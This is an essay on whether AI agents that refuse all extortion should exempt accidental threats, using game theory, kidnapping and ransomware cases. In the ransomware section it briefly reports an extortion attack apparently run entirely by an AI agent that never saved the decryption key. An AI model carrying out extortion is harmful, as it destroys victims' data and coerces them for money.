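# Should AI Agents Respond Differently to Accidental Threats and Deliberate Coercion?

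## Threats, accidents and the policy of never giving in

Extortion is threatening somebody with harm to get money or some other concession. One defence is to be known for always refusing, since extortionists have little reason to threaten a target that never gives in. The United States and Britain follow this policy towards terrorist kidnappers, and theorists of rational choice have discussed it as a rule for AI agents, which often have access to files and money. But some apparent threats come from faulty software or mistakes. Refusing to give in to these deters nobody, and the harm still happens. Designers therefore have to decide whether an agent should treat accidents differently from extortion.

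Suppose an AI agent keeps a firm's records, which are worth $1,000,000. It receives a message saying that it must send $1,000 within 24 hours or lose the records. In one version, an extortionist sent the message. He gains $1,000 if the agent pays. If the agent refuses, he erases the records, which costs him $500. In the other version, a fault in a contractor's billing software produced the message. The software will delete the records at the deadline unless the money arrives, but nobody at the contractor intended a threat. Paying saves the records in both versions.

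The extortionist's message is a deliberate threat, a harm that somebody announces or sets up to make the target do something. The billing notice is an accidental threat, an event that looks like a threat but comes from a fault or mistake rather than an attempt to influence the target. An agent with a refuse-all policy never complies with a demand backed by a threat, whether the threat is deliberate or accidental. An accident exemption would let the agent comply when it judges a threat to be accidental.

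### The moves in an extortion

The $1,000 demand and the $500 cost come from an example by Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Baumann describes the encounter as a sequence. The threatener decides whether to threaten and how much harm to threaten, the target gives in or does not, and the threatener then follows through or does not. With the firm's records in place of Bob's savings, and leaving out any cost of making the threat, the possible outcomes are these:

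| What happens | The firm | The extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
| Threat; the agent pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threat; the agent refuses; the extortionist erases the records | −$1,000,000 | −$500 |
| Threat; the agent refuses; the extortionist backs down | $0 | $0 |

After a refusal, erasing the records costs the extortionist $500 and earns him nothing, so he would back down if he cared only about the money at stake. His threat works only if the target believes he will carry it out anyway. He might do so to protect his reputation, or he might have automated the erasure so that it runs unless he stops it. The running example assumes that he has committed himself in some way like this. If he automated the erasure, the agent faces much the same process in both versions, one that will destroy the records unless money arrives.

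Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* diagrams this sequence and lists the conditions for extortion. Surrender must be the extorter's best outcome, or the threat has no point. For the victim, surrender must be worse than the default, which is what would have happened without a threat. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than backing down or never threatening, and the victim worse off than the default. The extortionist's message meets every condition. The conditions about the extorter don't apply to the billing fault, because software has no preferences and the contractor, who does have interests, is not taking any step in the sequence. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* similarly reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group and cannot come from mere circumstances.

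### Extortion, trade and retaliation

On payoffs alone, extortion looks like trade. Two parties settle on a payment that leaves each of them better off than if the talks had failed. Baumann separates the two by comparing outcomes with the default option:

- In positive-sum trade, the parties change what they do in a way that makes both better off than the default.
- In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it hands over resources. Following through usually harms the threatener too, or at least brings no benefit.
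- Retaliation also harms both sides, but it answers an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. A firm that spends more on suing a thief than it can recover is retaliating.

He suspects that people condemn extortion and tolerate retaliation for practical reasons. Most agents are worse off in a world with extortion, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep people cooperating.

All of this depends on the default, which Baumann himself calls a vague notion. Armstrong gives cases where the parties disagree about it. In 1962 the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. A photographer who sells a couple the pictures of their affair looks like a blackmailer, but less so if the couple wandered into his shot of somebody else and he is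 charging for the trouble of suppressing it. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, distinguished what normally happens from what morality requires. In his example, which Kiener recounts, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the default is what normally happens, but a threat if it is what morality requires.

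*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) avoids much of this difficulty with a factual legal test, which asks whether the threatened action would have occurred if no threat could have been made. If not, the threat is contrived, and preventing it leaves the recipient better off. If the action would have happened anyway, the message is a warning, and suppressing it hurts both sides because they lose the chance to agree on something better. The test does not require examining motive, though the lack of any other reason to do the harm is good evidence that a threat is contrived. Automating the erasure does not help the extortionist here either, because Elhauge counts steps taken to make a threat credible as part of the contrivance if nobody would have taken them without being able to threaten.

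Elhauge was writing about contracts and constitutional law, but his test also distinguishes the two versions of the running example well. An extortionist who couldn't send a message would have no reason to spend $500 erasing a stranger's records. The faulty billing software would delete the records even if it couldn't send a notice, and the firm would lose its chance to save them for $1,000, so the notice is in effect a warning, even though nobody meant to give one.

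### Why paying attracts threats

An extortionist decides whether to make a threat based on what he expects the target to do. If he thinks the agent will pay with probability *p*, his expected gain in dollars is 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. A firm's record of paying raises *p* towards 1, but if the firm has convinced everyone it will refuse, *p* falls towards 0, where a threat loses the extortionist about $500.

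Baumann gives three rough conditions under which extortion works well, and the running example easily meets all three. First, the threatener should have much to gain compared with what he can lose. Here he could gain $1,000 or lose $500. Second, the target should have little to gain from refusing compared with what it can lose. The firm could save $1,000 or lose a further $999,000. Third, carrying out the threat should hurt the target far more than the threatener. Alice's button does 20 times as much damage to Bob as to her, and the erasure does 2,000 times as much to the firm as to the extortionist.

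Other factors on his list, including counterthreats and the audience, change these numbers. Suppose Bob has his own button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and is certain to press it in reply. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and by the formula above she would need to be about 71% sure of payment before threatening made sense. The audience matters because threats are pointless among agents who never give in and are quick to punish extortionists, but attractive where most people pay. Anyone who hears that a target gave in has a new reason to threaten it, so meeting a demand may cost well above the sum demanded. A firm that has paid $1,000 to save records worth $1 million should also expect the next demand to be larger.

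An agent can learn to pay a manipulator without ever receiving an explicit threat. In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano considers an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A manipulator asks it for $100 on ten occasions and, whenever it refuses, spends $500 to cause it $150 of trouble. An agent that has learned to pay, and refuses one time in ten only to explore, hands over $900, of which the manipulator keeps $400 after costs. Each payment is cheaper than the trouble it avoids. Being known to pay also attracts more manipulators, but this happens too slowly to affect what the agent learns. Christiano adds that such an agent may be unable to tell a covert smear campaign against a change in its product from customers who honestly dislike the change. It could then mistake a deliberate threat for an ordinary fact about the world, which is the reverse of the accident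 problem.

Refusal prevents threats only when would-be threateners know about it, believe it and adjust to it. Even perfect knowledge might not be enough. Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener commits to following through and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that reasoning about whole policies does not remove this second possibility, because each side still has an incentive to make its own decision depend less on the other's. The deterrence argument therefore gives a reason to expect fewer threats but does not guarantee that there will be none.

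### The best act and the best policy

Once the message has arrived, paying is the better act in both versions, provided it saves the records, because it gives up $1,000 to keep $1,000,000. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) reaches the same result with a game-theoretic model of attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and sell back access. In the model, victims pay if they value the data more than the ransom, can afford the ransom and have reason to trust the attacker to restore the files.

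The choice looks different before any message arrives, because the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) is then choosing how the agent will respond to every demand it might receive. That choice affects how many extortionists send one. If a reputation for refusing kept them all away, the firm would lose nothing, whereas a policy of paying would cost $1,000 for each demand that came. Christiano says that paying a committed extortionist usually has the best consequences, but that having a policy of paying extortionists is a bad mistake.

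These answer different questions, and treating them as rival answers to the same question causes confusion. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, an essay on the theories of choice popular on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a separate name, "commitment theory", for the study of what an agent should bind itself to do in advance. Functional decision theory, the best known of those theories, has the agent choose as if it were setting the policy, even after the threat has arrived. Under either label, the case for refusing depends on the threats that the policy deters. In the running example, one erasure is as bad as a thousand payments, so the policy must deter a good many threats to justify refusing.

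### Whether refusal deters in practice

The longest record of no-concessions policies comes from kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied incidents from 2001 to 2013 in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. This is evidence that paying attracts threats, but there is less evidence that refusing prevents them. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that terrorists still kidnap more Americans than people of any other nationality, decades after the U.S. government adopted its policy. Kidnappers may not know of the policy or may not believe it, and some want publicity or a political crisis more than a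 ransom. Jenkins reports that Brandt, George and Sandler argue even more Americans would have been kidnapped without the policy. He thinks what happens to the kidnappers matters most, because kidnappings decline where the authorities catch them and break up their groups.

New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, however, finds that citizens of countries that pay ransoms do not appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. This need not contradict Brandt and his co-authors. Jenkins finds little sign that kidnappers in conflict zones select by nationality, and if they take whoever is at hand, one government's ransom encourages the kidnapping of everyone. By the same logic, a government that refuses to pay bears all the harm of refusing but shares the deterrent benefit with everyone else. That harm is serious. Of the hostages held by jihadist groups,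 eight in ten from the European Union went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

Britain is now extending the policy to computer crime. In *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 3 December, ministers said they would ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransomware demands. The ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure, but the government still has to put it into law (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). As the theory would suggest, the ban is meant to make these bodies "unattractive targets for criminals" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*). *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that 60% of respondents to the public consultation believed a ban would deter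 attacks on the organisations it covers. Respondents were more divided over exemptions.

### When there is nobody to deter

A policy might change what kidnappers and ransomware gangs expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates how to choose when a threat has no expectations. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one carries a 20% chance of death from cobras. The traveller need only compare the odds, because rocks and cobras don't respond to the traveller's plan. If an armed pursuer is on the far bank, however, the safe bridge is the obvious place for her to wait, so the best choice depends on which bridge she expects the traveller to take.

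The extortionist is like the pursuer, and the billing fault is like the rocks. One commenter on Christiano's essay makes the same contrast using an umbrella. People make threats because they expect the target to change its behaviour, but whether it rains doesn't depend on whether anyone would carry an umbrella. Likewise, the faulty software will send false notices just as often to a firm known for refusing to pay as to one that always pays.

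By refusing to pay the extortionist, the firm risks $1,000,000 but gains a reputation that may keep the next extortionist away. Refusing in the billing case carries the same risk with no benefit, because a software fault can't be deterred. Should an agent that never gives in to threats send the $1,000 when nobody is threatening it, if extortionists could then profit by pretending to be broken software?

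## Finding out what failed and whether the agent's policy affects it

The answer depends partly on what kind of accident happened. The failure may be in the message, the trigger for the harm, the mechanism for calling it off, or the choice of victim. In some of these cases, complying doesn't change whether the harm happens, so the agent loses nothing by refusing.

### False alarms and faults that do real harm

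In a false alarm, only the message is wrong. Suppose the contractor's staff are testing a template for final notices and send it to every customer by mistake. The agent reads that it must pay $1,000 or lose the records, but the contractor's software has no access to the records and nothing will happen at the deadline. If the agent pays, the firm loses the compliance cost (what the target loses by doing what the threat demands, here $1,000) and gets nothing in return, so a refuse-all policy gives the best result.

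The billing fault is worse because the harm is real and, if the firm can't reach the contractor in time, only paying will stop it. An accident exemption is meant for this case. But the stray template and the real notice may match word for word, so the agent can't tell from the message alone whether paying would prevent any harm.

### Ransomware that nobody can reverse

Sometimes the criminals behind a ransomware attack have no key to unlock the files. The harm is then real, and the threat may be deliberate, but paying won't restore the files.

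The NotPetya malware, which spread in 2017, showed each victim a ransom demand and an "installation ID" to send to the attackers. In earlier malware of this type, the ID contained the information the attackers needed to recover the decryption key. Securelist's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* found that NotPetya's ID was random data, and concluded that the aim was probably destruction rather than money. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* independently reached the same view and called the ransom demand a lure for the media. The random ID alone doesn't settle the matter, because the attackers could have kept a private table matching each ID to a key, as one reader of the Securelist analysis pointed out. But victims had little hope of recovering their files in any case, because the email provider had shut down the address for confirming payment, according to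 the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA.

Programming mistakes can have the same effect. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) describes ransomware that criminals began advertising in December 2025. Decrypting a piece of data requires both a key and a nonce, a random number generated for that piece. The ransomware encrypts four chunks of any file larger than 128 KB, each with a new nonce, but saves only the last nonce, so nobody, including the criminals, can recover the other three chunks. Smaller files are recoverable, but most databases, backups and office documents are larger than 128 KB. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes another program with a bug that makes it encrypt files on some servers with the wrong public key, so the criminals' decryption tool doesn't work on them. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, reports an extortion attack, apparently run from start to finish by an AI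 agent, in which the agent never saved the key.

The decryption tools for other ransomware fail only some of the time. LockBit, a group that rented its ransomware to criminals known as affiliates, often gave paying victims tools that didn't work, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Healthcare organisations that use a criminal group's tool recover about two thirds of their files on average, according to a survey cited in Global News' *Ransomware group LockBit apologizes saying ‘partner’ was behind SickKids attack*.

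An unreliable key can still be worth buying if the agent considers only the current decision. In the running example, a 0.1% chance of saving the records is worth $1,000, which is the full cost of complying. The agent would need to be almost certain that the mechanism was broken to justify refusing on that basis alone.

### Extortion that reaches the wrong victim

In September 2020, ransomware disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. The attackers had addressed their ransom note to Heinrich Heine University, which is affiliated with the hospital. When police told them they had hit a hospital, they dropped the demand and immediately supplied the decryption key, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre. German officials said the attackers apparently hadn't known they were attacking an emergency clinic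 (Fortune, 2020).

The harm continued after the extortion stopped. Decryption took nearly two weeks, and the hospital cancelled hundreds of operations. It also turned away a woman with an aortic aneurysm, who died shortly after reaching another hospital 32 kilometres away. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation but concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

This was a deliberate threat because the attackers set up the harm to make a victim pay. They were mistaken only about who the victim was. Paying might have secured the key, but the attackers gave it up without payment after hearing about their mistake.

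A LockBit affiliate attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) on 18 December 2022. On 31 December LockBit apologised, said it had blocked the "partner" responsible and offered a free decryption tool. SickKids asked outside experts to assess the tool but never used it. The hospital paid nothing and had restored about 80% of its priority systems by 5 January, according to National Observer's *Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto says most systems operating following ransomware* (2023).

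The evidence of a mistake is much weaker here. LockBit complained that the affiliate had broken its rules, not that he had confused the hospital with another target. It also did not expel him. The National Crime Agency found that he stayed active until February 2024, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms. Criminals using LockBit's services attacked more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies in all. One security researcher told Global News that the apology was probably meant for other affiliates, who might have been disgusted enough to move to a rival group. The free tool was also much less useful by then, because the hospital had restored over 60% of its priority systems without it.

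### Would a reputation for refusing make the event rarer?

An agent that knows what failed can tell what paying would achieve this time, but not whether paying will lead to more such events. To find that out, the agent should ask whether events like this one would be rarer if agents like it were known to refuse. If so, the event is policy-dependent, meaning that how often such events happen depends on how their targets are known to respond.

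Let *P* be the number of such events each year if these agents are known to pay, and *R* the number if they are known to refuse. If *P* and *R* are equal, refusing deters nothing. If *R* is smaller, refusing prevents *P* − *R* events a year, but the agents must still bear the harm from the remaining *R*. Suppose firms would receive 100 false notices a year if they paid and 90 if they refused. The number of notices depends on the policy, but only slightly, and refusing would prevent 10 notices a year but result in 90 erasures.

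The question is about a class of events because refusing a demand doesn't change the fact that it was sent. "Agents like this one" has to include everyone the sender can't or doesn't bother to distinguish from the target. The Düsseldorf hospital's own reputation couldn't have protected it, because the attackers didn't know they were attacking it. But they would have had less reason to try if universities or ransomware victims in general had been known never to pay. The attack was therefore policy-dependent, even though the hospital couldn't have deterred it alone.

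Attackers may keep trying even when many of them fail. Of the 194 affiliates the National Crime Agency identified, up to 114 appear never to have received a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join. The hope of a large payment may be enough to attract criminals. If so, attacks won't become much rarer until refusal to pay is both common and well known.

If NotPetya's makers wanted destruction rather than money, a reputation for refusing to pay would not have stopped them. VECT's users attack for money, so they would attack less if victims were known to refuse, even though the bug that destroys the files is an accident. Paying NotPetya's makers would not have changed their plans, but it might have encouraged other criminals who did want money.

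### Mortgages and bandits

An agent that refused every demand backed by a harm would stop paying its mortgage when the bank warned of repossession, and would lose the house. This is a standard objection to policies of never giving in. The usual reply is that the bank isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, because repossession serves its own interests. The bank recovers the money it lent, whether or not the warning changes what the borrower does. Similarly, a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay in order to find one who does. The extortionist, by contrast, gains nothing by erasing the records. Elhauge's legal test gives the same result, since the bank would repossess the house even if it couldn't send a warning.

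Under the policy-dependence test, a fall in the number of demands is a gain only if the target would have been better off had it never dealt with whoever makes the demands. Borrowers don't meet this condition. If they were known never to pay, banks would send fewer demands because they would stop lending, and borrowers would lose loans they wanted. The firm does meet it, since it would be better off if the extortionist had never heard of it.

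Bandits are a harder case. Suppose they demand half of a village's wheat and threaten to kill the farmers and take all of it if they refuse. If the wheat is worth more to the bandits than what they would lose in a fight, they gain by attacking even when farmers refuse, so a reputation for refusing won't keep them away. If they would lose more than the wheat is worth, they come only because farmers give in. Bandits who are bluffing therefore have good reason to look ready to attack. An exception for parties that are simply pursuing their own interests gives others a reason to pretend they qualify, just as an exception for accidents does.

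### The stone and the boulder

A bank has interests, but Mikhail Samin considers a threatener that doesn't seem to respond to its target at all. His example is a stone with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed in advance, in a game where the payoffs are known. He argues that an agent should look at what the other party does and ignore how it works inside, so it should treat the stone like any other threatener. He recommends giving in with a probability low enough to make threats unprofitable, and refusing outright if the agent knows nothing about the other party's payoffs. He says agents that follow this rule will have far fewer stones thrown at them.

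A critic objected that this can't be right for real stones. A boulder rolling towards your car has no payoffs for you to know, and you still swerve. You also swerve for a charging animal that is too simple to predict what drivers do. But if agents swerve for boulders, other agents have an incentive to look like boulders.

Samin replied that an agent using functional decision theory swerves for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to come at it, but not for a boulder that somebody made or sent to influence it. An agent that turns itself into a boulder because it expects somebody to swerve is making a threat, even if it never considered this particular target.

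The reply is sensible, but it abandons the advice to ignore how the other party works, because the agent now has to know where the boulder came from. Samin also asked for a realistic example in which somebody's ability to pass for a boulder would be a problem. A feigned accident (a deliberate threat presented as a malfunction or mistake) is one. An extortionist could send the firm a copy of the contractor's billing notice, and an agent that had correctly decided to pay for faults and refuse extortionists would still not know what to do. Another participant in the discussion answered that being deceived is a problem of uncertainty rather than of decision theory. That may be true, but a designer still has to deal with it.

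Samin's reply contains two tests: whether giving way brings more boulders, and whether somebody made the boulder to influence the target. They usually give the same answer, but not always.

### A messenger with no discretion

Suppose the extortionist hires someone to deliver the demand and erase the records if the money doesn't arrive. The messenger can't negotiate, extend the deadline or call anything off, so arguing with them won't change the outcome, just as arguing with a boulder wouldn't. Companies do something similar when they tell customer service staff to give complainants nothing and never escalate a call.

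Samin's reply works well here. The extortionist chose to send the messenger and will collect the money, so his expectations matter rather than the messenger's. If extortionists knew that firms refuse to pay, they would hire fewer messengers.

The answer is the same if the police arrest the extortionist before the deadline but the messenger carries on. Nobody may be left to collect the $1,000, but such messengers exist only because extortionists expect firms to pay. The agent should therefore ask why such messengers appear, rather than who would profit from this payment. The arrest may still make an exception less harmful, if the agent can confirm the arrest and other extortionists wouldn't arrange one to get paid.

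### An agent that cannot back down

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An extortionist who automates the erasure similarly gives up the ability to back down, which leaves the target to prevent it by giving in.

According to Samin's reply, the driver's reason for throwing the wheel away is what matters. If he did it to make others swerve, then drivers who never swerve for such people will meet fewer of them. A storage company might automate deletion for a different reason, such as freeing disk space by clearing the data of customers who have stopped paying. The company can't stop the deletion at the last minute either, but it didn't automate the process to pressure anyone.

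The difficult case is an agent that commits itself to threatening everyone, however they respond. Its threats are deliberate, because it wants to extract money, but refusing won't deter it because it has made itself as unresponsive as a boulder. Samin would refuse, arguing that such agents expect at least some targets to give in and that fewer of them would exist if none did. This holds only if whoever creates these agents considers, at some stage, how targets behave. DiGiovanni argues that there is an incentive to make one's own decision depend less on the other side's, which is a reason to doubt that the creators always will. If what targets do really has no effect on whether an agent exists or how it behaves, refusing brings the harm without any deterrence.

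Some accidental threats may also have been shaped by how people respond to them, without anyone intending it. People who fly into a rage when crossed usually aren't calculating anything, but if others tend to give way to angry people, upbringing or evolution could favour a quick temper. In that case, quick tempers might be less common if people rarely gave way to them.

### A careless operator

Now suppose the billing software is an AI agent and the contractor is its operator. The contractor doesn't want to threaten anybody. For $5,000 a year, the contractor could test the software well enough to prevent ten false notices. Without that testing, each notice would result in a customer's records being deleted unless the customer paid $1,000.

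If the customers pay and never ask for refunds, the faults bring the contractor $10,000 a year, and testing would cost it that income as well as the $5,000. If the customers refuse, they lose their records and presumably leave. If each departing customer costs the contractor $2,000 in lost business, testing would save it $20,000. A contractor that cared only about money would then test the software if it knew customers would refuse, but not if it knew they would pay.

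These notices are all accidents, since nobody made the software faulty to influence the customers. Under Samin's test of origin, each notice therefore counts as a natural boulder, and the agent should pay. Under Samin's second test, whether giving way brings more boulders, the agent has a reason to refuse. The second test explains deterrence better, because the contractor responds to what accidents cost it even though it never intended a threat.

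The contractor doesn't have to work any of this out. It might try several versions of the billing agent and keep whichever collected the most money, without noticing that this version sends false notices. A less honest operator might leave the fault in deliberately. The customers shouldn't necessarily refuse to pay in either case. By refusing, they lose ten sets of records a year, which the firm values at $10,000,000 in total, to save $10,000 in payments. Making the contractor liable for its accidents could give it the same reason to test the agent as refusal would, at far lower cost.

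### Why an accident can still be policy-dependent

"Accidental" describes how an event came about, while "policy-dependent" describes what makes such events more or less frequent. Either property can occur without the other:

| | Rarer if targets are known to refuse | Equally common either way |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The $1,000 extortion; attacks by VECT's users | NotPetya, if its makers wanted only destruction |
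| Accidental | False notices from a contractor that tests its software only when faults cost it money | False notices from a contractor whose care doesn't depend on how customers respond |

The case for refusing depends on whether the agent's policy affects future events (the columns), rather than on intent (the rows). Refusing the careless contractor can prevent some future harm even though the contractor intended none, while refusing NotPetya's makers, who intended a great deal of harm, would have prevented nothing. Intent matters for other purposes, such as deciding whom to blame. It also provides some evidence about whether the agent's policy has an effect, since most people who make threats want something and most faults involve no one who would respond to the policy. But if an accident exemption depended only on intent, the agent would pay the careless contractor every time and give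 it no reason to improve. The better ground for an exemption is that paying would avert the harm without making such events more common.

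## Calculating whether never giving in survives mistakes

A refuse-all policy may keep extortionists away, but the firm loses its records whenever a real fault occurs. Whether the policy does more good than harm depends on how common such faults are and whether extortionists can see the policy before they act. If they can't see it, any chance of a real fault, however small, makes paying the better choice. If they can, refusing is better as long as faults are rare enough, which for the $1,000 demand means at most about one in a thousand.

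### A game with two equilibria

Suppose the extortionist has automated the erasure, so that a refusal triggers it. He decides whether to threaten, the agent decides what it would do if threatened, and neither sees the other's decision before choosing.

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | Firm $0; extortionist $0 | Firm $0; extortionist $0 |
| Threat | Firm −$1,000; extortionist +$1,000 | Firm −$1,000,000; extortionist −$500 |

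A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. "Threat, pay" is one, because the extortionist would give up $1,000 by not threatening and the agent would lose another $999,000 by refusing. "No threat, refuse" is another, because the extortionist would lose $500 by threatening and the agent can't improve on $0 when nobody threatens it.

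The second equilibrium seems to be the outcome a refuse-all policy is meant to produce, but refusing does the agent no harm there only because no threat ever arrives. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of these concepts, analyses a game with the same structure and argues that such an equilibrium would not hold, because the player who is supposed to make the damaging move cannot commit to it and would prefer another move when the time came. In the usual example, a chain store threatens to fight any rival that enters its market. Here the firm corresponds to the store, the extortionist to the rival, and refusing to the fight, which hurts both sides.

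### Trembling hands

*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) proposed a way to rule out equilibria like this one. Each player is assumed to have a small probability of making an unintended move, called a tremble, and everyone knows this. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of trembles, equilibria of the game with trembles approach it as the probabilities shrink towards zero.

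Let *ε* be the probability that the extortionist sends a threat by mistake. An agent that would pay loses $1,000 × *ε* on average, and an agent that would refuse loses $1,000,000 × *ε*. The difference is only about a tenth of a cent if *ε* is one in a billion, but refusing is worse for every *ε* above zero. No pattern of trembles can therefore support "no threat, refuse", so that equilibrium fails the test. "Threat, pay" passes, because each player strictly prefers its own move when the other nearly always makes its equilibrium move.

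Van Damme reports a shortcut for two-player games: an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In the table above, refusing is never better than paying, and it is much worse if a threat arrives.

The billing fault is a tremble of this kind, since it produces a demand nobody intended and destroys the records if the agent refuses. But Selten's test is a weak reason to abandon refusal, because it depends only on whether mistakes are possible, not on how often they happen. It also compares the agent's options with the extortionist's behaviour held fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. A firm would gladly give up a tenth of a cent if refusing deterred even one extortionist.

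### Why costlier mistakes being rarer doesn't help

Selten allowed any pattern of trembles. In 1978, Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* added the assumption that players take more care to avoid worse mistakes. In his "proper equilibrium", if one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the player makes it far less often. As the trembles shrink to zero, so does the ratio of the worse mistake's probability to the lesser one's.

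The extortionist has reason to avoid threatening a refusing agent, since doing so would cost him $500. But however rarely he does it by mistake, the agent does better by paying when it happens. Myerson also proved that every proper equilibrium is perfect, so an equilibrium that fails Selten's test must also fail Myerson's.

Myerson was fixing a different flaw, which Weibull (2013) illustrates in *Finite games in normal form, part II* by giving the chain store's rival a third option that amounts to harming himself. No sensible rival would choose this option, but adding it makes the bad equilibrium trembling-hand perfect.

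The same thing can happen with extortion. Suppose the extortionist could also botch his threat by signing his own name and forgetting to set up the erasure, which would leave him $10,000 worse off whatever the agent did. The agent would lose $1,000 by paying a botched threat and nothing by refusing it. If botched threats are more than 999 times as likely as working ones, refusing is the better bet, so "no threat, refuse" passes Selten's test. It still fails Myerson's test, because against an agent that refuses, a working threat costs the extortionist $500 and a botched one costs him $10,000. Botched threats must therefore be much rarer than working ones, so the agent should pay.

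The ratio of 999 to 1 also applies to accidents. The contractor's stray template, which looked like a final notice but could do no harm, resembles the botched threat. An agent that can't tell stray templates from real faults should ignore both if the templates are more than 999 times as common. Under Myerson's assumption, stray templates would be the more common mistake, since sending one harms the contractor much less than deleting a customer's records. An operator would have to count both to find out whether the templates are 999 times as common.

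### When the extortionist still has to choose

The result changes if the extortionist hasn't automated anything. Suppose that sending the threat costs him $1 and that, after a refusal, he must decide whether to spend $500 on erasing the records. Erasing them would gain him nothing, so he backs down. The agent can foresee this and will refuse, and because the extortionist can foresee the refusal, he makes no threat.

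The agent should now refuse even if the extortionist might erase the records by mistake after a refusal, as long as the chance of that is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the expected loss equals the $1,000 demand. Myerson's assumption that costlier mistakes are much rarer also supports refusing, because threatening a refuser and then erasing the records costs the extortionist $501, while threatening and backing down costs him $1. This defence of refusal doesn't apply to a faulty billing system, which can't back down.

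The result also depends on how trembles are defined. Selten treated each slip as independent, so someone who threatens by mistake is no more likely than anyone else to carry out a threat by mistake. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) examines a different kind of tremble, in which each player has a small chance of being irrational from the start and following a fixed plan. A senseless threat is then evidence about what the sender will do next. The agent should refuse only if fewer than one in a thousand people who send senseless threats would also spend $500 to carry them out, which is much harder to believe.

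Refusing one extortionist to deter the next is harder to justify than it looks, as Selten showed in 1978. Suppose a firm knows it will face exactly 20 automated threats, each from a different extortionist who can see how the earlier ones fared. It pays the last one because it has no reputation left to protect. Refusing the nineteenth therefore can't deter the twentieth, so it pays the nineteenth too, and so on back to the first. Van Damme notes that even people who accept this reasoning tend not to act on it, and that later models make early refusals rational by adding a tiny chance that the target prefers to fight. An ordinary target will then act as though it prefers to fight while many rounds remain, so a small doubt about the target can restore the deterrence that a small chance of a mistaken threat undermined.

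### Choosing the policy first

An operator can fix the agent's policy and publish it, which is more direct than building a reputation. In economics, a game in which one player commits first is a Stackelberg game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the first player must be unable to go back on the commitment and that the second player must see it before moving. Software that cannot make exceptions would meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet, as the history of no-concessions policies suggests.

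If both hold, the extortionist compares his options after learning what the agent will do. He threatens the agent if it will pay and leaves it alone if it will refuse, so paying costs the firm $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. If there is also a small probability *ε* of a mistaken threat, refusing costs $1,000,000 × *ε* on average, which is below $1,000 whenever *ε* is below 0.1%. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) applies vanishing trembles, which are mistake probabilities that shrink toward zero, to commitment games in general. In this game, refusing remains the better choice under such trembles because the agent's choice now affects whether the extortionist makes a deliberate threat.

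The operator could also commit the agent to paying at random, with a fixed probability. The extortionist profits only if the agent pays more than one time in three, so an agent that paid 30% of the time would still deter him. This would also reduce the average loss from an accident from $1,000,000 to $700,300. Samin's advice about the stone is in effect the same.

Such a policy leaves little room for error. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in almost all games, the best commitment withstands small errors by the other player if it is a single definite action, but not if it is a random mixture. An extortionist expects to lose only $50 by threatening an agent that pays 30% of the time, compared with $500 if it never pays. A slight misjudgement could therefore lead him to threaten the agent that sometimes pays, at an average cost to the firm of $700,300. The operator would also need to know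 the extortionist's costs to calculate the threshold. Flat refusal has a larger safety margin against extortionists but loses more from accidents.

### Mechanical blackmail

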